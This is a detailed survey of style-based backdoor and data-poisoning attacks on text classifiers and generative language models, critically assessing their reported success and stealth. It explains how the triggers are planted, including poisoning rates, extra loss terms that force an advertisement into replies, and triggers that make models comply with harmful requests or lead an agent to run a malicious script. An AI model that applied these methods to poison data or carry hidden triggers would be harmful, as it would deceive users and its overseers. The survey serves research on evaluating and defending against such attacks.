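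The extra loss, L_a, mattered much less than the style. Removing it lowered the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 94.70% to 92.16% and slightly raised clean accuracy. An attacker who could only supply data, and who used a stand-in for the victim model to choose the style, would therefore have done nearly as well on SST-2. Qi and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and one dataset, and the extra loss could matter more where the style is harder to learn.

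They also repeated the reader test from *Hidden Killer*. The annotators' F1 score was 15.09 for biblical sentences, against 85.37 for rare words and 83.33 for the fixed sentence. Together with the F1 scores for normal sentences, these imply that the annotators caught only 4 of the 40 biblical sentences and wrongly flagged 9 normal ones, but caught 35 of the 40 sentences with each kind of inserted trigger.

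Some of the biblical sentences barely sound biblical, such as "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise". Another, in which a "stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord", would stand out among film reviews. Asking annotators whether a sentence looked human-written also favoured the attack, because a sentence can look human-written and still be out of place in a film review.

### Keeping the message intact

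*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents LISM, an attack that, like StyleBkd, uses a style-transfer model to paraphrase each text into the trigger style. The paraphrase is designed to preserve most of the original's harmful meaning, since an attacker trying to get an abusive post past a filter gains nothing if the paraphrase removes the abuse. It is also designed to show almost none of the abnormalities that detection algorithms look for.

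Pan and colleagues also wanted the poisoned texts to share almost no words or phrases, since many defences search for words that correlate strongly with one label. They tested LISM on five model architectures, three security-critical tasks, three styles and three countermeasures, and report that it was effective and stealthy. Its main addition to StyleBkd is a setting where the triggered text must still serve the attacker's purpose after rewriting.

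STRAP's rewrites often fall short of that standard. You et al. had five graduate students label the sentiment of SST-2 texts. The students' majority label matched the intended one for 97 of 100 original texts, but for only 89 of STRAP's 100 tweet-style rewrites and 78 of its 100 biblical ones. An earlier attempt used crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who matched the intended label on just 103 of 199 original texts, hardly better than guessing. The quality of a human evaluation therefore depends heavily on who does it.

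### Rewriters that leave a trace of their own

An automatic rewriter changes text in consistent ways, and an attacker can use these changes as the trigger without specifying a style. In *KALLIMA*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) did this with back-translation, using Google Translate to turn each text into Chinese and back into English. The result tends to be more formal, which they attribute to the news and encyclopaedia articles that translation systems mostly learn from. Back-translation shifts verbs into the present tense, corrects prepositions and completes fragments, so that "but certainly hard to hate" becomes "but it's hard to hate". An automatic formality score averaged 0.18 for the original SST-2 texts and 0.84 for the back-translated ones.

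Like Turner and colleagues with their images, Chen and colleagues left the labels correct and made each example harder to classify before adding the trigger. In their framework, Kallima, they trained k stand-in classifiers, masked each word w of a text x in turn, and scored the word by how much the stand-ins' confidence fell:

I(w) = (1/k) · Σⱼ [ fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x with w masked) ],

where fⱼ is the probability that stand-in j gives to the correct class. Starting from the highest-scoring word, they substituted words that BERT proposed for the same position, and stopped once the probability had fallen by more than a set threshold or half the words had changed. In a news item on genetics, replacing "cot death" with "sleep death" and "mutations" with "mutants" lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.70. A person would still file the item under the same topic.

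The success rates for back-translation against BERT were:

| Dataset | Share of target class poisoned | Labels changed | Labels correct | Labels correct, text made harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10% | 81.03% | 66.72% | 80.02% |
| OLID | 5% | 92.06% | 88.11% | 93.24% |
| AG's News | 10% | 78.60% | 32.83% | 71.58% |

Keeping the labels correct weakened the attack, but making the texts harder recovered most of the loss. The trigger did worst on AG's News. Chen and colleagues suggest that news is already formal, so added formality is difficult to detect there, much as the tweet style was on SST-2. The low poisoning rate also played a part, since 10% of one class is only 2.5% of that dataset. Success passed 90% when they poisoned 32% of the class. They judged naturalness by perplexity and automatic similarity scores, and had five people label the sentiment of 60 texts for each kind of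 trigger. They did not test whether readers could pick out the translations.

Li and colleagues extended the idea from translators to language models in general. For their attack, BGMAttack, they asked ChatGPT to rewrite texts in clearly different words while keeping the sentiment and approximate length, without specifying a style. The trigger is whatever distinguishes ChatGPT's choice of words from a human's, which classifiers can learn even when nobody can describe it. They relabeled the rewritten texts as the target class and poisoned about 15% of the training data.

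With BERT, the attack succeeded 90.24% of the time on SST-2 and between 98.19% and 99.48% on AG's News and the three sets of longer reviews, for an average of 97.35%. Clean accuracy fell by 5.4 points on SST-2 and by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the others. A likely reason for the larger drop on SST-2 is that a text of about 19 words shows little of its author's style, so the model could not cleanly separate ChatGPT's sentences from human ones and learned some wrong labels for ordinary reviews. Further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate to 56.14% on SST-2, while it stayed above 84% on the other four datasets. On AG's News, poisoning only 3% of the data gave a success rate of 91.02%.

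Other rewriting models also worked. Attacks using BART, an older model that Li and colleagues used to summarise each text, had an average success rate of 96.89%. BART's version of one product review begins "It was not to be. Not like it was." and stays incoherent to the end, so a high success rate evidently doesn't require the rewritten text to make sense.

The evidence that BGMAttack's text sounds natural consists of automatic measures and a few examples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that independent human evaluation is still needed. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average perplexity of about 38, while the original texts averaged 92. Li and colleagues treat the lower perplexity as a sign of stealth, but text that is much more fluent than the data around it is also unusual. The rewrite in their own example is hard to call inconspicuous, since it changes a customer's complaint that fake silver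 turned a finger green into "my digit acquired a green hue".

### Prompted styles with correct labels

LLMBkd, an attack by You and colleagues, again uses a named style as the trigger, but has a language model write the text. StyleBkd needs a collection of texts in the trigger style and a rewriter trained on them, whereas LLMBkd needs only an instruction to GPT-3.5. You and colleagues tried 14 styles, including those of Jane Austen, a lawyer, a sports commentator and a sheep, as well as a default in which GPT-3.5 rewrote the text with no style specified.

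LLMBkd keeps the labels correct by controlling the content as well as the style. When the target class is "positive", GPT-3.5 writes the training texts in the trigger style with mildly positive sentiment, and later writes the test texts in the same style with negative sentiment. For news topics, where changing the content is harder, LLMBkd restyles only articles that already belong to the target class.

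The rewrites also follow SST-2's formatting, which has no capitals at the start of sentences and extra spaces around punctuation. Otherwise a model could have learned to label properly formatted reviews as positive, and the experiment would have measured the effect of formatting instead of style.

The attacker can also select the most useful texts to poison with. To do this, the attacker trains a clean model of the same type as the victim and ranks the candidate texts by how little probability the model gives to the target class. The texts that the model misclassifies go into the training set first. This step picks texts that are already hard to classify, whereas Kallima altered texts to make them harder.

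At a poisoning rate of 1%, with this selection, the attacks on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, had these success rates:

| Dataset | STRAP, biblical | GPT-3.5, biblical | GPT-3.5, no style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 45.0% | 96.7% | 39.7% |
| HSOL (abusive tweets) | 40.0% | 99.9% | 85.4% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written hate speech) | 79.1% | 99.0% | 50.3% |
| AG's News (topics) | 80.4% | 99.9% | 96.1% |

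GPT-3.5 beat STRAP by a wide margin with nominally the same style, probably because it applies the style far more heavily. STRAP turned "routine, harmless diversion" into "Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones", while GPT-3.5 produced "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance", whose style is unmistakable to both readers and classifiers.

The last column is close to a test of BGMAttack under stricter conditions, with correct labels and a fifteenth as much poisoned data. GPT-3.5's own writing style was nearly as good a trigger as Bible style on news, but much weaker on short film reviews, which fits what Li and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

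You and colleagues measured naturalness by changes in perplexity and grammatical errors, and GPT-3.5's rewrites of SST-2 texts did better than the originals on both. The students who labelled sentiment agreed with the intended label on 98 of 100 biblical rewrites and all 100 tweets, so LLMBkd's labels were correct. But the researchers didn't ask whether the texts looked out of place. They concede that a distinctive style such as the Bible's may work better as a backdoor but also be easier to spot, and suggest that an attacker could look for a "sweet spot" between the two.

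### One attribute instead of a whole style

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) presents AttrBkd, an attack that uses a single stylistic feature as the trigger. A full style such as biblical English combines many features, including archaic words, inverted sentences, repetition and a formal tone. A language model, usually Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites texts to show the chosen feature, and the texts keep their correct labels.

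They describe three ways to find a suitable attribute:

- **From an existing attack.** A language model lists five stylistic attributes of each poisoned text. The attacker groups attributes that mean nearly the same thing and picks one from among the most frequent groups.
- **From the clean data.** LISA, an existing tool, scores texts on 768 readable statements about style, such as "The author is avoiding the use of numbers." The attacker picks a statement that rarely applies to the clean texts.
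- **By invention.** A language model sees a few example attributes and proposes new ones.

The first method was the most consistent. With 5% of SST-2 poisoned, success rates ranged from 58.8% to 99.2% for four attributes found by the second method, and from 83.6% to 99.4% for four invented attributes.

You and Lowd also ran the most direct test of concealment in this group of papers. They recruited seven students, all native English speakers, and showed them 200 poisoned and 200 clean SST-2 texts in mixed pages of 20. The students picked out the texts that seemed not to belong. The share of poisoned texts they missed is the attack's invisibility rate. The table sets it beside the success rate against RoBERTa at 5% poisoning, first for five existing triggers with correct labels and then for one attribute derived from each:

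| Trigger | Attack success | Missed by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence about a 3D movie | 95.7% | 22.1% |
| Syntactic template | 80.6% | 37.9% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 36.4% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 54.3% |
| Rewriting with no style | 10.9% | 93.6% |
| *Attribute:* emphasis on 3D visuals | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| *Attribute:* short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 64.3% |
| *Attribute:* old-fashioned diction | 99.7% | 45.0% |
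| *Attribute:* informal language and internet slang | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| *Attribute:* conversational, engaging tone | 83.3% | 76.4% |

The three rewriting styles show the trade-off between attack success and stealth. Biblical style nearly always worked, but readers usually noticed it. Almost no one noticed plain rewriting, but it almost never worked, and tweet style fell in between. A style that is rare in the clean data is easier for the model to learn, as with syntactic templates, but its unfamiliarity also makes it easier for readers to notice.

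Using a single style attribute as the trigger eases the trade-off between attack success and stealth but doesn't remove it. Old-fashioned diction worked as well as the full biblical style, and readers missed it 8.6 points more often. They missed slang 10 points more often than the tweet style. You and Lowd report an average improvement of 15.6 points over the original triggers, but most of that comes from replacing the inserted sentence with an emphasis on 3D visuals. The inserted sentence was not a style, and the emphasis on 3D visuals isn't really one either, since it changes what the review talks about.

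The percentages are imprecise because each row is based on only 20 texts, so differences of 10 points could be due to chance. The students had also just done two other exercises with poisoned texts and seen worked examples, and half of what they read was poisoned, so an ordinary data reviewer would probably miss more. These conditions also help explain why the students caught most of the GPT-3.5-style biblical text written by Llama 3, while Qi and colleagues' annotators caught a tenth of STRAP's fainter version.

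Syntactic sentences were easier to spot here than in *Hidden Killer*, where annotators rarely caught them. In a separate labelling exercise, the students' majority label matched the intended sentiment for only 17.7% of the syntactic texts. Much of the syntactic attack's success may therefore have come from texts that were effectively mislabelled. Poison selection could have made this worse, because it favours supposedly positive texts that a clean model classifies as negative.

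The automatic measures that the earlier papers relied on did not match readers' judgements. The inserted sentence, which readers found most easily, scored highest on ParaScore, a measure of paraphrase quality. Neither ParaScore nor a standard measure of sentence similarity correlated strongly with human judgements in You and Lowd's study. This especially weakens the evidence that BGMAttack is stealthy.

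As the rewriting model, Llama 3 expressed the attributes more strongly than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Mixtral, and attacks using its texts often succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 1% of the data poisoned. The other models wrote subtler texts, but attacks using them could require poisoning more of the data.

All these reader tests used SST-2, so it remains unclear how strict the trade-off is outside film reviews. Across thousands of texts, a classifier can detect a slight preference for certain words that no reader would notice in a single text, and longer texts provide more evidence of it. On AG's News, GPT-3.5's rewrites with no named style reached 96.1% success at 1% poisoning. If readers overlook such rewrites in news as often as they overlooked Llama 3's in film reviews, concealing the trigger there would reduce the attack's effectiveness very little.

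## How much of the measured success comes from the backdoor

An attack success rate counts every triggered input that the model assigns to the target class, whatever the reason. Inserting a word such as "cf" leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so any success must come from the backdoor or from the model's ordinary mistakes. A paraphrase changes the whole text, so success can have other causes. Suppose an attacker restyles a hostile film review and the backdoored model classifies it as positive. The trigger may have activated the backdoor, but the rewriter may instead have turned the review into praise, making "positive" the correct label, or produced text so odd that a model trained only on clean data would misclassify it too. The success rate includes all three cases, although only the first requires a backdoor.

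### Fooling a clean model with style alone

The paper that introduced StyleBkd shows how common the other two outcomes can be. In it, Qi and colleagues also describe StyleAdv, an adversarial attack that leaves the model unchanged and searches for inputs it gets wrong. StyleAdv uses STRAP to rewrite a sentence in five styles and tries the rewrites on the model one at a time. Because STRAP's output varies with its random seed, the search can repeat the styles until a rewrite changes the model's answer or the attacker has used 50 queries. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran a similar search with SCPN, the paraphraser used for the syntactic trigger.

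These are the percentages of sentences on which the search fooled a model with no backdoor:

| Dataset | Rewriter | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | STRAP | 91.47 | 95.51 | 96.21 |
| SST-2 | SCPN | 52.84 | 59.98 | 64.73 |
| HateSpeech | STRAP | 51.25 | 59.03 | 31.00 |
| HateSpeech | SCPN | 6.56 | 7.56 | 1.36 |
| AG's News | STRAP | 58.36 | 80.70 | 89.54 |
| AG's News | SCPN | 32.98 | 30.91 | 51.04 |

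Three annotators checked 200 of the successful SST-2 rewrites from each method. By majority vote, only 49.5% of STRAP's rewrites and 43% of SCPN's kept the original sentiment. If the sample is representative, STRAP made BERT misclassify about 45% of the sentences while preserving their sentiment. It changed the sentiment of about as many others, and BERT may have classified those correctly.

These figures suggest that StyleBkd's success rate may be inflated, but they don't show by how much. A backdoor attacker gets one rewrite in one style, while StyleAdv gets up to 50 across five styles. StyleAdv also keeps only the rewrites that changed the model's answer, which favours those that changed the sentiment. Suppose 10 out of 100 rewrites reverse the sentiment, and the model classifies those 10 correctly but misclassifies 10 of the other 90. The model's answer has changed for 20 rewrites, so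 the search keeps those. Only half of them have the original sentiment, although 90 of the 100 rewrites did. Without this selection, the sentiment survives more often, as You and colleagues' students found with STRAP's biblical rewrites.

### Subtracting a clean model's score

A direct test is to give the triggered inputs to a clean model. Qi and colleagues had trained clean versions of all three victims, but their results table gives only the accuracy of these models and leaves the attack success column blank. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, supplied the missing numbers for both the style attack and the syntactic one. They proposed a metric called the attack success rate difference:

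ASRD = | ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p) |.

Here f_p is the model trained on poisoned data, f_c is the same kind of model trained on clean data, and T_p is the set of triggered test inputs. If an attack succeeds 95% of the time on the poisoned model and 20% of the time on the clean one, only the remaining 75 points need to be attributed to the poisoning. The subtraction removes both kinds of false success, since a clean model will usually give the target label to a text whose meaning has moved to the target class, and will also misclassify confusing texts.

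For BERT, the results in per cent were:

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | SST-2 | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Inserted words | OLID | 8.24 | 100 | 91.76 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntax | OLID | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Syntax | AG's News | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
| Biblical style | SST-2 | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
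| Biblical style | HateSpeech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |
| Biblical style | AG's News | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |

Results were similar for the other styles and models. Across four styles and three models, poisoning added between 6 and 18 points on SST-2, between 8 and 16 on AG's News, and less than 5 on HateSpeech. Shen and colleagues concluded that the style attack on HateSpeech "can not be regarded as a backdoor attack".

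They also claim more broadly that most of the errors caused by stealthy attacks have nothing to do with the trigger. Their results support this for style but not for syntax. They call an attack significantly overestimated when the clean model's rate is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. The syntactic attack exceeds this threshold only on SST-2, barely for BERT and by a wide margin for the BiLSTM (47.59% clean, 93.08% poisoned). On the other two datasets, nearly all of the syntactic attack's success depends on the poisoning.

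The difference can also be small when the model has learned the trigger. If a clean model already sends 80% of the inputs to the target class, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. To account for this limit, we can divide the difference by the share of inputs that the clean model doesn't send to the target class. In the invented example, that is 75 points out of 80, or 94%. For BERT and biblical style, it is about 74% on SST-2 and 86% on AG's News, but only 11% on HateSpeech. So BERT probably learned biblical style as a trigger on two of the three datasets, but an attacker with STRAP hardly needed the backdoor.

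### Whether the clean-model figures are right

Shen and colleagues' explanation works only if a clean BERT classifies about 80% of negative reviews as positive once STRAP has restyled them. They offer two reasons why this would happen. Some rewrites are unlike anything in the training data, and a perplexity-based filter put 21.1% of the poetry-style test sentences in this group. In others, the rewriting changed the true label. They show four examples of these, including "this is the great work of polanski", but don't estimate how many there are.

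The two reasons together don't seem enough to account for 80%. The students who labelled biblical rewrites disagreed with the intended sentiment, or could not settle on one, in about a fifth of cases. Strange wording would make a two-class model err in both directions, so something else must push the errors towards "positive". STRAP may do this by adding praise. In the one StyleAdv example that Qi and colleagues print in full, the original calls a film "an eye-opener", and four of the five rewrites call it a "great" one.

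Other experiments are hard to reconcile with the clean-model figures. On AG's News, three quarters of the articles lie outside the target class, so a clean rate of 83.27% implies that a single biblical rewrite of each article would mislead BERT on roughly 60% of all articles. StyleAdv reached 58.36% with up to 50 attempts and four more styles. On SST-2, You and Lowd ran the biblical StyleBkd attack with correct labels and 5% poisoning, and their *poisoned* RoBERTa gave the target label only 66.5% of the time. RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT and the set-ups differ in other ways, but a poisoned model should not respond to the trigger less often than a clean one.

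The comparison may also mix models from two laboratories. All nine of Shen and colleagues' poisoned-model figures for biblical style, and five of the six for syntax, match the originally published figures to two decimal places. Shen and colleagues probably copied these figures and trained only the clean models. If so, any difference in how the two groups generated or filtered the rewrites also affects the ASRD. The sixth syntactic figure, 94.09% for BERT on AG's News, is almost six points below the published one, so the true ASRD there is probably closer to 94 points than to 88.

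For syntax there is an independent check. Jin, Wang and Shang (2022), in *WeDef*, were testing a defence and wanted to know how low a perfect one could bring the success rate. They reasoned that no defence should have to beat a model that never saw poisoned data, so they trained BERT without the poisoned examples and ran the attacks on it:

| Dataset | Clean BERT, inserted words | Clean BERT, syntax | Poisoned BERT, syntax |
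|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 12.73% | 12.53% | 96.47% |
| IMDb | 16.72% | 16.40% | 99.69% |
| AG's News | 3.05% | 3.23% | 99.81% |

The clean model misclassified syntactic paraphrases no more often than texts with a few added words, which suggests that its errors on the paraphrases are mostly ordinary mistakes. After subtracting those errors, the syntactic attack's success rate is still at least 83 points on every dataset. The clean model's error rate on SST-2 is evidently a rough measure when taken from a single run, because Jin and colleagues' figure is half of Shen and colleagues', though both used BERT, the same template and the same target class. Even with the higher figure, most of the syntactic attack's success would come from the backdoor. The style figures have not been checked in a comparable way, and Qi and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

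### Whether the rewrite kept the meaning

Comparing against a clean model can't reveal every effect of a bad paraphrase, because some effects arise in training. If the paraphraser in a clean-label attack turns some positive reviews negative, the victim model trains on wrong labels and may learn to classify negative text as positive. The clean model isn't trained on those examples, so ASRD includes their whole effect as if the trigger had caused it. Someone has to check the paraphrased texts to find these label errors.

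Researchers usually check automatically whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. A sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, processes both texts, and the similarity of the two vectors is used as a measure of similarity in meaning. Cheng and colleagues' review lists two such encoders as the standard way to measure whether a poisoned text is still valid. For SCPN's syntactic paraphrases, *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) gives average scores of 0.72 on SST-2, 0.70 on AG's News and 0.65 on OLID. Li and colleagues, who used ChatGPT as the rewriter, scored their own texts at 0.78 and the syntactic ones 0.06 lower. Hou and colleagues' scores for the same kind of paraphrase are far lower, at 0.05 to 0.17, which makes it more likely that the texts were paired incorrectly.

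Human ratings were much less reassuring than a score of 0.7. In You and Lowd's study, seven students compared 20 SST-2 texts with their triggered versions and rated how well each version kept the meaning, from 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings with two automatic scores. Llama 3 wrote the last three kinds of text.

| Trigger | Readers' rating | Sentence encoder | ParaScore |
|---|---|---|---|
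| Inserted sentence | 3.27 | 0.818 | 0.939 |
| Syntactic template | 2.10 | 0.690 | 0.911 |
| Biblical style | 3.69 | 0.577 | 0.883 |
| Tweet style | 3.83 | 0.599 | 0.884 |
| Rewriting with no style | 3.91 | 0.647 | 0.913 |

The encoder ranks the syntactic paraphrases above everything Llama 3 wrote, while readers rank them last by a wide margin. SCPN tends to reuse the original's words but lose its meaning, and similarity scores seem to be higher when texts share words.

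A rewrite can drop a "not" and keep almost everything else, so even a good measure of similarity would not show whether the label still fits. *BITE* (2022), a study of triggers made of several added or substituted words, therefore rates similarity and label consistency separately. Rewrites by large language models usually keep the label. In You and Lowd's study, students agreed with the intended label on all of Llama 3's tweet-style and unstyled texts and on 86.7% of the biblical ones, compared with 92.9% of the original reviews. Agreement was far lower on the syntactic texts, though each of these figures rests on at most 20 texts.

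### What recent papers report

Shen and colleagues' metric has not become routine. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) defines attack success on the backdoored model alone. You and Lowd made the most thorough human checks of meaning and labels in this literature, but their main results give a clean model's accuracy without showing how often it assigns triggered texts to the target class. One of their failed attacks provides partial evidence. Even poisoned models rarely assigned Llama 3's unstyled rewrites to the target class, so a clean model is unlikely to do so often. The backdoor therefore probably accounts for most of the success of Llama 3's biblical texts, unless biblical wording confuses a clean model far more than plain rewording does. Lou and colleagues reported a clean baseline, though apparently an inflated one.

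*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan et al., 2026) reports neither how often a clean model produces the attacker's target on restyled inputs nor a test of whether restyling preserved the meaning. The prompt tells the rewriting model not to change the meaning, and the paper measures stealth with perplexity and two automatic detectors. The missing clean-model baseline matters for the experiments on news topics, where a clean model could also choose the target class by mistake, but much less when the target is a fixed sentence advertising a website, which a clean model would almost never write by accident.

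## Writing style as the trigger in generative language models

The attacks described so far send triggered inputs to a chosen class. A generative language model has no classes, so the attacker chooses what kind of text the trigger should produce. In Wei and colleagues' attack, the model adds a sentence advertising a website to an otherwise normal reply. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, a fixed remark about humanity and artificial intelligence usually replaces the reply. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* studies models that refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. The text can also cause an action, as with one target in *ConfGuard*, a command intended to make an AI agent download and run a malicious script.

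### Scoring generated text

A fixed sentence is the easiest target to score, because a program can search the reply for it. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* uses a looser rule, counting an attack as successful if the reply's BERTScore against the target sentence is above 0.85. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how closely two texts match. Clean accuracy uses the same threshold but compares the reply with a reference answer. Even models without a backdoor pass that test only 16% to 19% of the time, since most instructions have many good answers. So an unchanged clean accuracy is weak evidence that the backdoor did no damage.

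Compliance with harmful requests is harder to score. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* counts every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so a garbled answer or an unusually worded refusal would also count. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had GPT-4o judge whether replies complied. For their other attacks, they chose outputs that need no such judgement, namely gibberish, which raises perplexity, and a switch from English to German. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to recognise garbled replies and a text-matching rule to detect replies that repeat earlier instructions.

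A clean model's score matters more when the target is compliance with harmful requests than when it is an advertisement, because a clean model may already comply with some harmful requests, and odd phrasing could make it comply with more. The main results in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* don't include a clean model's answers to restyled requests, but after a defence removed the backdoor, three models complied with only 1% to 7% of harmful requests in Shakespearean English. The style alone probably explains little of the attack's success, although the defence also gave the models extra training in refusing.

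### How BadStyle works

Wei and colleagues call their attack BadStyle. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a backdoored model, and a company uses it to process emails or support tickets. The attacker then submits a ticket containing a passage in the trigger style. The model drafts an otherwise normal reply that contains an advertisement, and an employee may forward the reply or save it as a template for other customers.

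The attacker chooses a style and has a language model rewrite ordinary instructions in that style without changing their meaning. The attacker pairs each rewritten instruction with a normal answer followed by the advertisement, then fine-tunes the victim model on these pairs and on unaltered examples. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

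Three of the six styles, Bible, Poetry and Shakespeare, come from the earlier attacks on classifiers. The other three are closer to everyday writing. Informal imitates colloquial language, Legal imitates legal provisions, and Structure turns a request into a sequence of steps, so that a question about databases begins "First, identify a data structure." Llama 3.1 8B generated the poisoned examples for all six styles.

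Wei and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning often failed to plant the backdoor. Its loss counts every token (a word or part of a word) of the desired reply equally. If a normal answer has 190 tokens and the advertisement has 10, the advertisement accounts for only a twentieth of the tokens, and the model can reduce its loss considerably without learning when to add it. They therefore added two terms:

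L = L_ft + λ_f · L_force + λ_s · L_sup.

L_ft is the ordinary fine-tuning loss over clean and poisoned examples, and the two λs set the weights of the new terms. Let x be an instruction, T(x) its restyled version, y the normal answer and t₁, …, tₙ the tokens of the advertisement. For each poisoned example, the forcing term is

L_force = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | T(x), y, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

which falls as the model becomes more likely to write the advertisement after its answer. For each clean example, the suppression term is

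L_sup = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log(1 − P(tᵢ | x, y, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

which grows when the model is inclined to write the advertisement without the trigger. The ordinary loss already contains the probabilities in L_force, so that term simply gives the advertisement more weight, however long the answer is. Only an attacker who controls training can add either term.

### How often the style attacks succeed

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and a DeepSeek model. They used 500 training examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and poisoned about 100 of them (20%). They then tested each model on 200 instructions.

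While testing a backdoor scanner, they also repeated the fine-tuning ten times for each model and trigger, apparently with the same losses. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models:

| Style | Ordinary loss | With added terms | With added terms, mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 75.9% | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| Poetry | 68.6% | 89.9% | 84.8% |
| Shakespeare | 60.8% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
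| Informal | 50.3% | 82.9% | 62.5% |
| Legal | 48.6% | 86.0% | 80.8% |
| Structure | 57.5% | 95.1% | 87.5% |

The added terms raised success by 30 points on average, largely because of Llama 3.1, which gained an average of 71 points compared with 17 for the other three models. With the ordinary loss, the Structure trigger worked 1.5% of the time on Llama 3.1, while inserting the rare word "cf" worked 98.5% of the time. Llama 3.1 could evidently learn to add the advertisement from this data, but had trouble linking it to a style.

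Average success across all styles and models was 82% over the ten repeated runs, compared with 91% in the main experiment, which suggests that the main results were somewhat lucky. The Informal trigger's success rate on Llama 3.1 dropped from 90.5% to 49.3%.

Wei and colleagues also tried BadStyle without training a backdoor into the model. They hid a rule about the trigger style, with examples, in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text). The attack worked better on more capable models. On support tickets, success rates for the six styles ranged from 23% to 41% with Phi-4 and from 59.5% to 91.5% with GPT-4.

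Other attacks have planted style triggers with ordinary fine-tuning alone. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* rewrites instructions in an emotional tone, such as hostile and impatient, and gives them to a victim who trains the model independently. With 364 poisoned instructions, or 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on four models with about 7 billion parameters. On three newer models, including Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 98.75% to 99.5% of the time.

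Two differences from BadStyle probably made this easier. The emotional rewrites are often extreme, with capitals, swearing and rows of exclamation marks. The model also usually starts its reply with the target sentence, while the victim model in BadStyle has to finish a normal answer before adding the advertisement.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, mixing 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 ordinary ones was enough to make Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral comply with 87% to 93% of harmful requests written in Shakespearean English. When the trigger was a syntactic template instead, they complied with 55% to 78%. These are again small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

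### Accidental activation

A style trigger could go off by accident because people do write informally, in legal prose and in anger, whereas a rare string almost never appears in a message by chance. Wei and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of unrestyled inputs for which the model produced the advertisement. On Alpaca instructions, with the added loss terms, it was at most 7.5% for every style and model except the Legal style on Llama 3.1, where it was 13%.

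They then gave the same models 200 customer support tickets, a kind of text absent from the fine-tuning data. Each cell shows the success rate on restyled tickets, followed by the false positive rate on ordinary ones:

| Style | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 2.5% | 97.0% / 1.5% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| Poetry | 100% / 3.0% | 100% / 5.5% | 99.0% / 17.0% | 93.5% / 9.5% |
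| Shakespeare | 98.5% / 1.0% | 97.5% / 3.5% | 94.0% / 0.5% | 98.0% / 0.5% |
| Informal | 92.0% / 3.0% | 90.5% / 9.5% | 81.5% / 9.5% | 87.0% / 2.0% |
| Legal | 88.0% / 11.0% | 90.0% / 73.5% | 97.5% / 13.0% | 94.5% / 16.5% |
| Structure | 100% / 3.5% | 97.5% / 2.5% | 86.5% / 10.5% | 95.0% / 36.5% |

When the Legal style was the trigger, Llama 3.1 advertised the website in nearly three quarters of its replies to tickets that had not been restyled. Restyling a ticket raised the rate by only 16.5 percentage points, so the trigger had little effect on the behaviour. Support tickets tend to be formal and often list steps in order, which would explain why Legal and Structure had the highest false positive rates.

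Resemblance to the trigger does not explain all the false positives. A fixed sentence about a 3D movie, which customers would have no reason to write, also had a false positive rate of 36.5% on Llama 3.1. The added loss terms are part of the cause. On Alpaca, they raised that trigger's false positive rate on Llama 3.1 from 1.5% to 19.5%, and the Legal trigger's from 1% to 13%. In those cases, the forcing term seems to have made the advertisement more likely in general, and the suppression term did not fully offset the increase. On the other three models, the added terms usually lowered the false positive rate.

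Even a low false-positive rate could expose the attack. At the 1% to 2.5% measured for the Bible trigger, a company that handled 1,000 ordinary tickets would send 10 to 25 unexplained advertisements. With the hidden system prompt, by contrast, GPT-4 had no false positives on tickets with any of the six styles. This may be because the prompt names the style, whereas a fine-tuned model has to learn the style's limits from about 100 examples.

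None of these rates measure what happens when a customer naturally writes in the trigger style. Wei and colleagues did not test human-written legal text or casual messages as separate groups, or whether a model with a Bible trigger also responds to Shakespearean English. The Informal trigger's false positive rate was 2% to 9.5% on the tickets they used, but a casually written complaint may contain everything the model learned to respond to. The rate for such messages could be closer to the attack's success rate of 81.5% to 92%.

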